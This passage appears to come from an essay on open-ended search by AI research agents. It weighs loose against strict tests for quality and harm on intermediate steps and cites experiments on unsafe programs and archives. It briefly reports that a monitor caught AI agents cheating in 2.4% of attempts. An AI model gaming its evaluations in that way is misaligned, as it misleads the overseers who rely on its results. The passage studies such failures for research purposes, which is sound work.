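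The scores kept rising as the proposals converged, so convergence may have been a reasonable response to a fixed goal. But if the favoured method has a flaw that the benchmarks miss, nearly all the proposals will share it. A separate monitor also found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts.

The trial avoided the problem of selective discovery. A bad method produced a small, badly behaved model that nobody had to use, so the agents could try hundreds of methods safely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure.

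### The odd steps that lead to discoveries

One objection to any limit is that it will exclude the strange intermediate steps that lead to discoveries. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that invents obstacle courses along with agents to cross them, and explains that a chain of novel steps sometimes solves a problem that was never the goal. A judge that assesses each step by its immediate value may reject a step that the eventual solution depends on.

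This can happen in research too. *SailSearch* (2026) describes a project on hard optimization problems in which an AI agent recommended abandoning a line of work after several early comparisons. The work continued after further discussion and led to an intermediate program that solved three of four test problems of a particular size. The researchers selected this episode and others afterwards, so the example can't show how often abandoning an unpromising idea is a mistake.

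Cao and Yang's account explains why early judgments can be wrong. They measure the value of a new concept partly by whether it shortens later solutions by more than the length of its own description. Suppose a programmer writes a 30-line function that saves four lines in every program that uses it. After five programs, it has saved only 20 lines, and a judge that reviewed it then would delete it. After 20 programs, it would have saved 80.

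The usual reply is to use a minimal criterion loose enough for clumsy first attempts to pass. Suppose a discovery needs ten intermediate steps, and each independently has the same chance of passing the test:

| Chance that each step passes | One possible route | Five possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 13% |
| 90% | 35% | 88% |
| 98% | 82% | over 99.9% |

A strict test eliminates most long chains, while a loose one keeps most of them, especially if there are several routes to the discovery. The last column is optimistic, because a judge that rejects one route may reject the others for the same reason.

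Removing the limit altogether doesn't work either, because novelty search then wanders, as it did in the maze without outer walls. In *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017) found that rewarding quality as well as novelty can help a search find useful intermediate steps. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of AI agents doing research on chip-design software, recommends setting a demanding standard for the final result without prescribing how to reach it. The agents could keep a correct intermediate result but still had to continue working.

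These replies work well for quality but less well for harm. If a designer loosens a harm test from stopping 99.9% of dangerous items to stopping 98%, 20 times as many get through. A sensible search would therefore use a loose test for quality and a strict one for harm. It would still miss any discovery whose intermediate steps are themselves dangerous.

Sometimes the search can keep even those steps, as long as it doesn't run them. In the permission experiments, Zhang and colleagues separated the programs used as starting points for editing from the programs that ran. When only the running programs had to pass the current tests, 46 of the 432 starting points were unsafe, but none of the programs that ran were unsafe on the main tests. Two of the 72 final programs behaved unsafely in additional tests.

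But unsafe programs were not always good material for further work. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair each of 42 failed programs in two ways. Six rounds of editing the failed version left 14 programs unsafe, while six rounds of going back to the original and editing that left only one. An archive that keeps its failures should therefore also keep the safe versions they came from.

This approach depends on being able to store and study an item without causing harm. That is possible with a faulty permission check in a closed test system, but it may not be possible with instructions for making a dangerous biological agent, which someone could copy from the archive and use. If harm can start with the discovery, the search has to avoid the item altogether, as it would in Ecoffet and colleagues' image benchmark.
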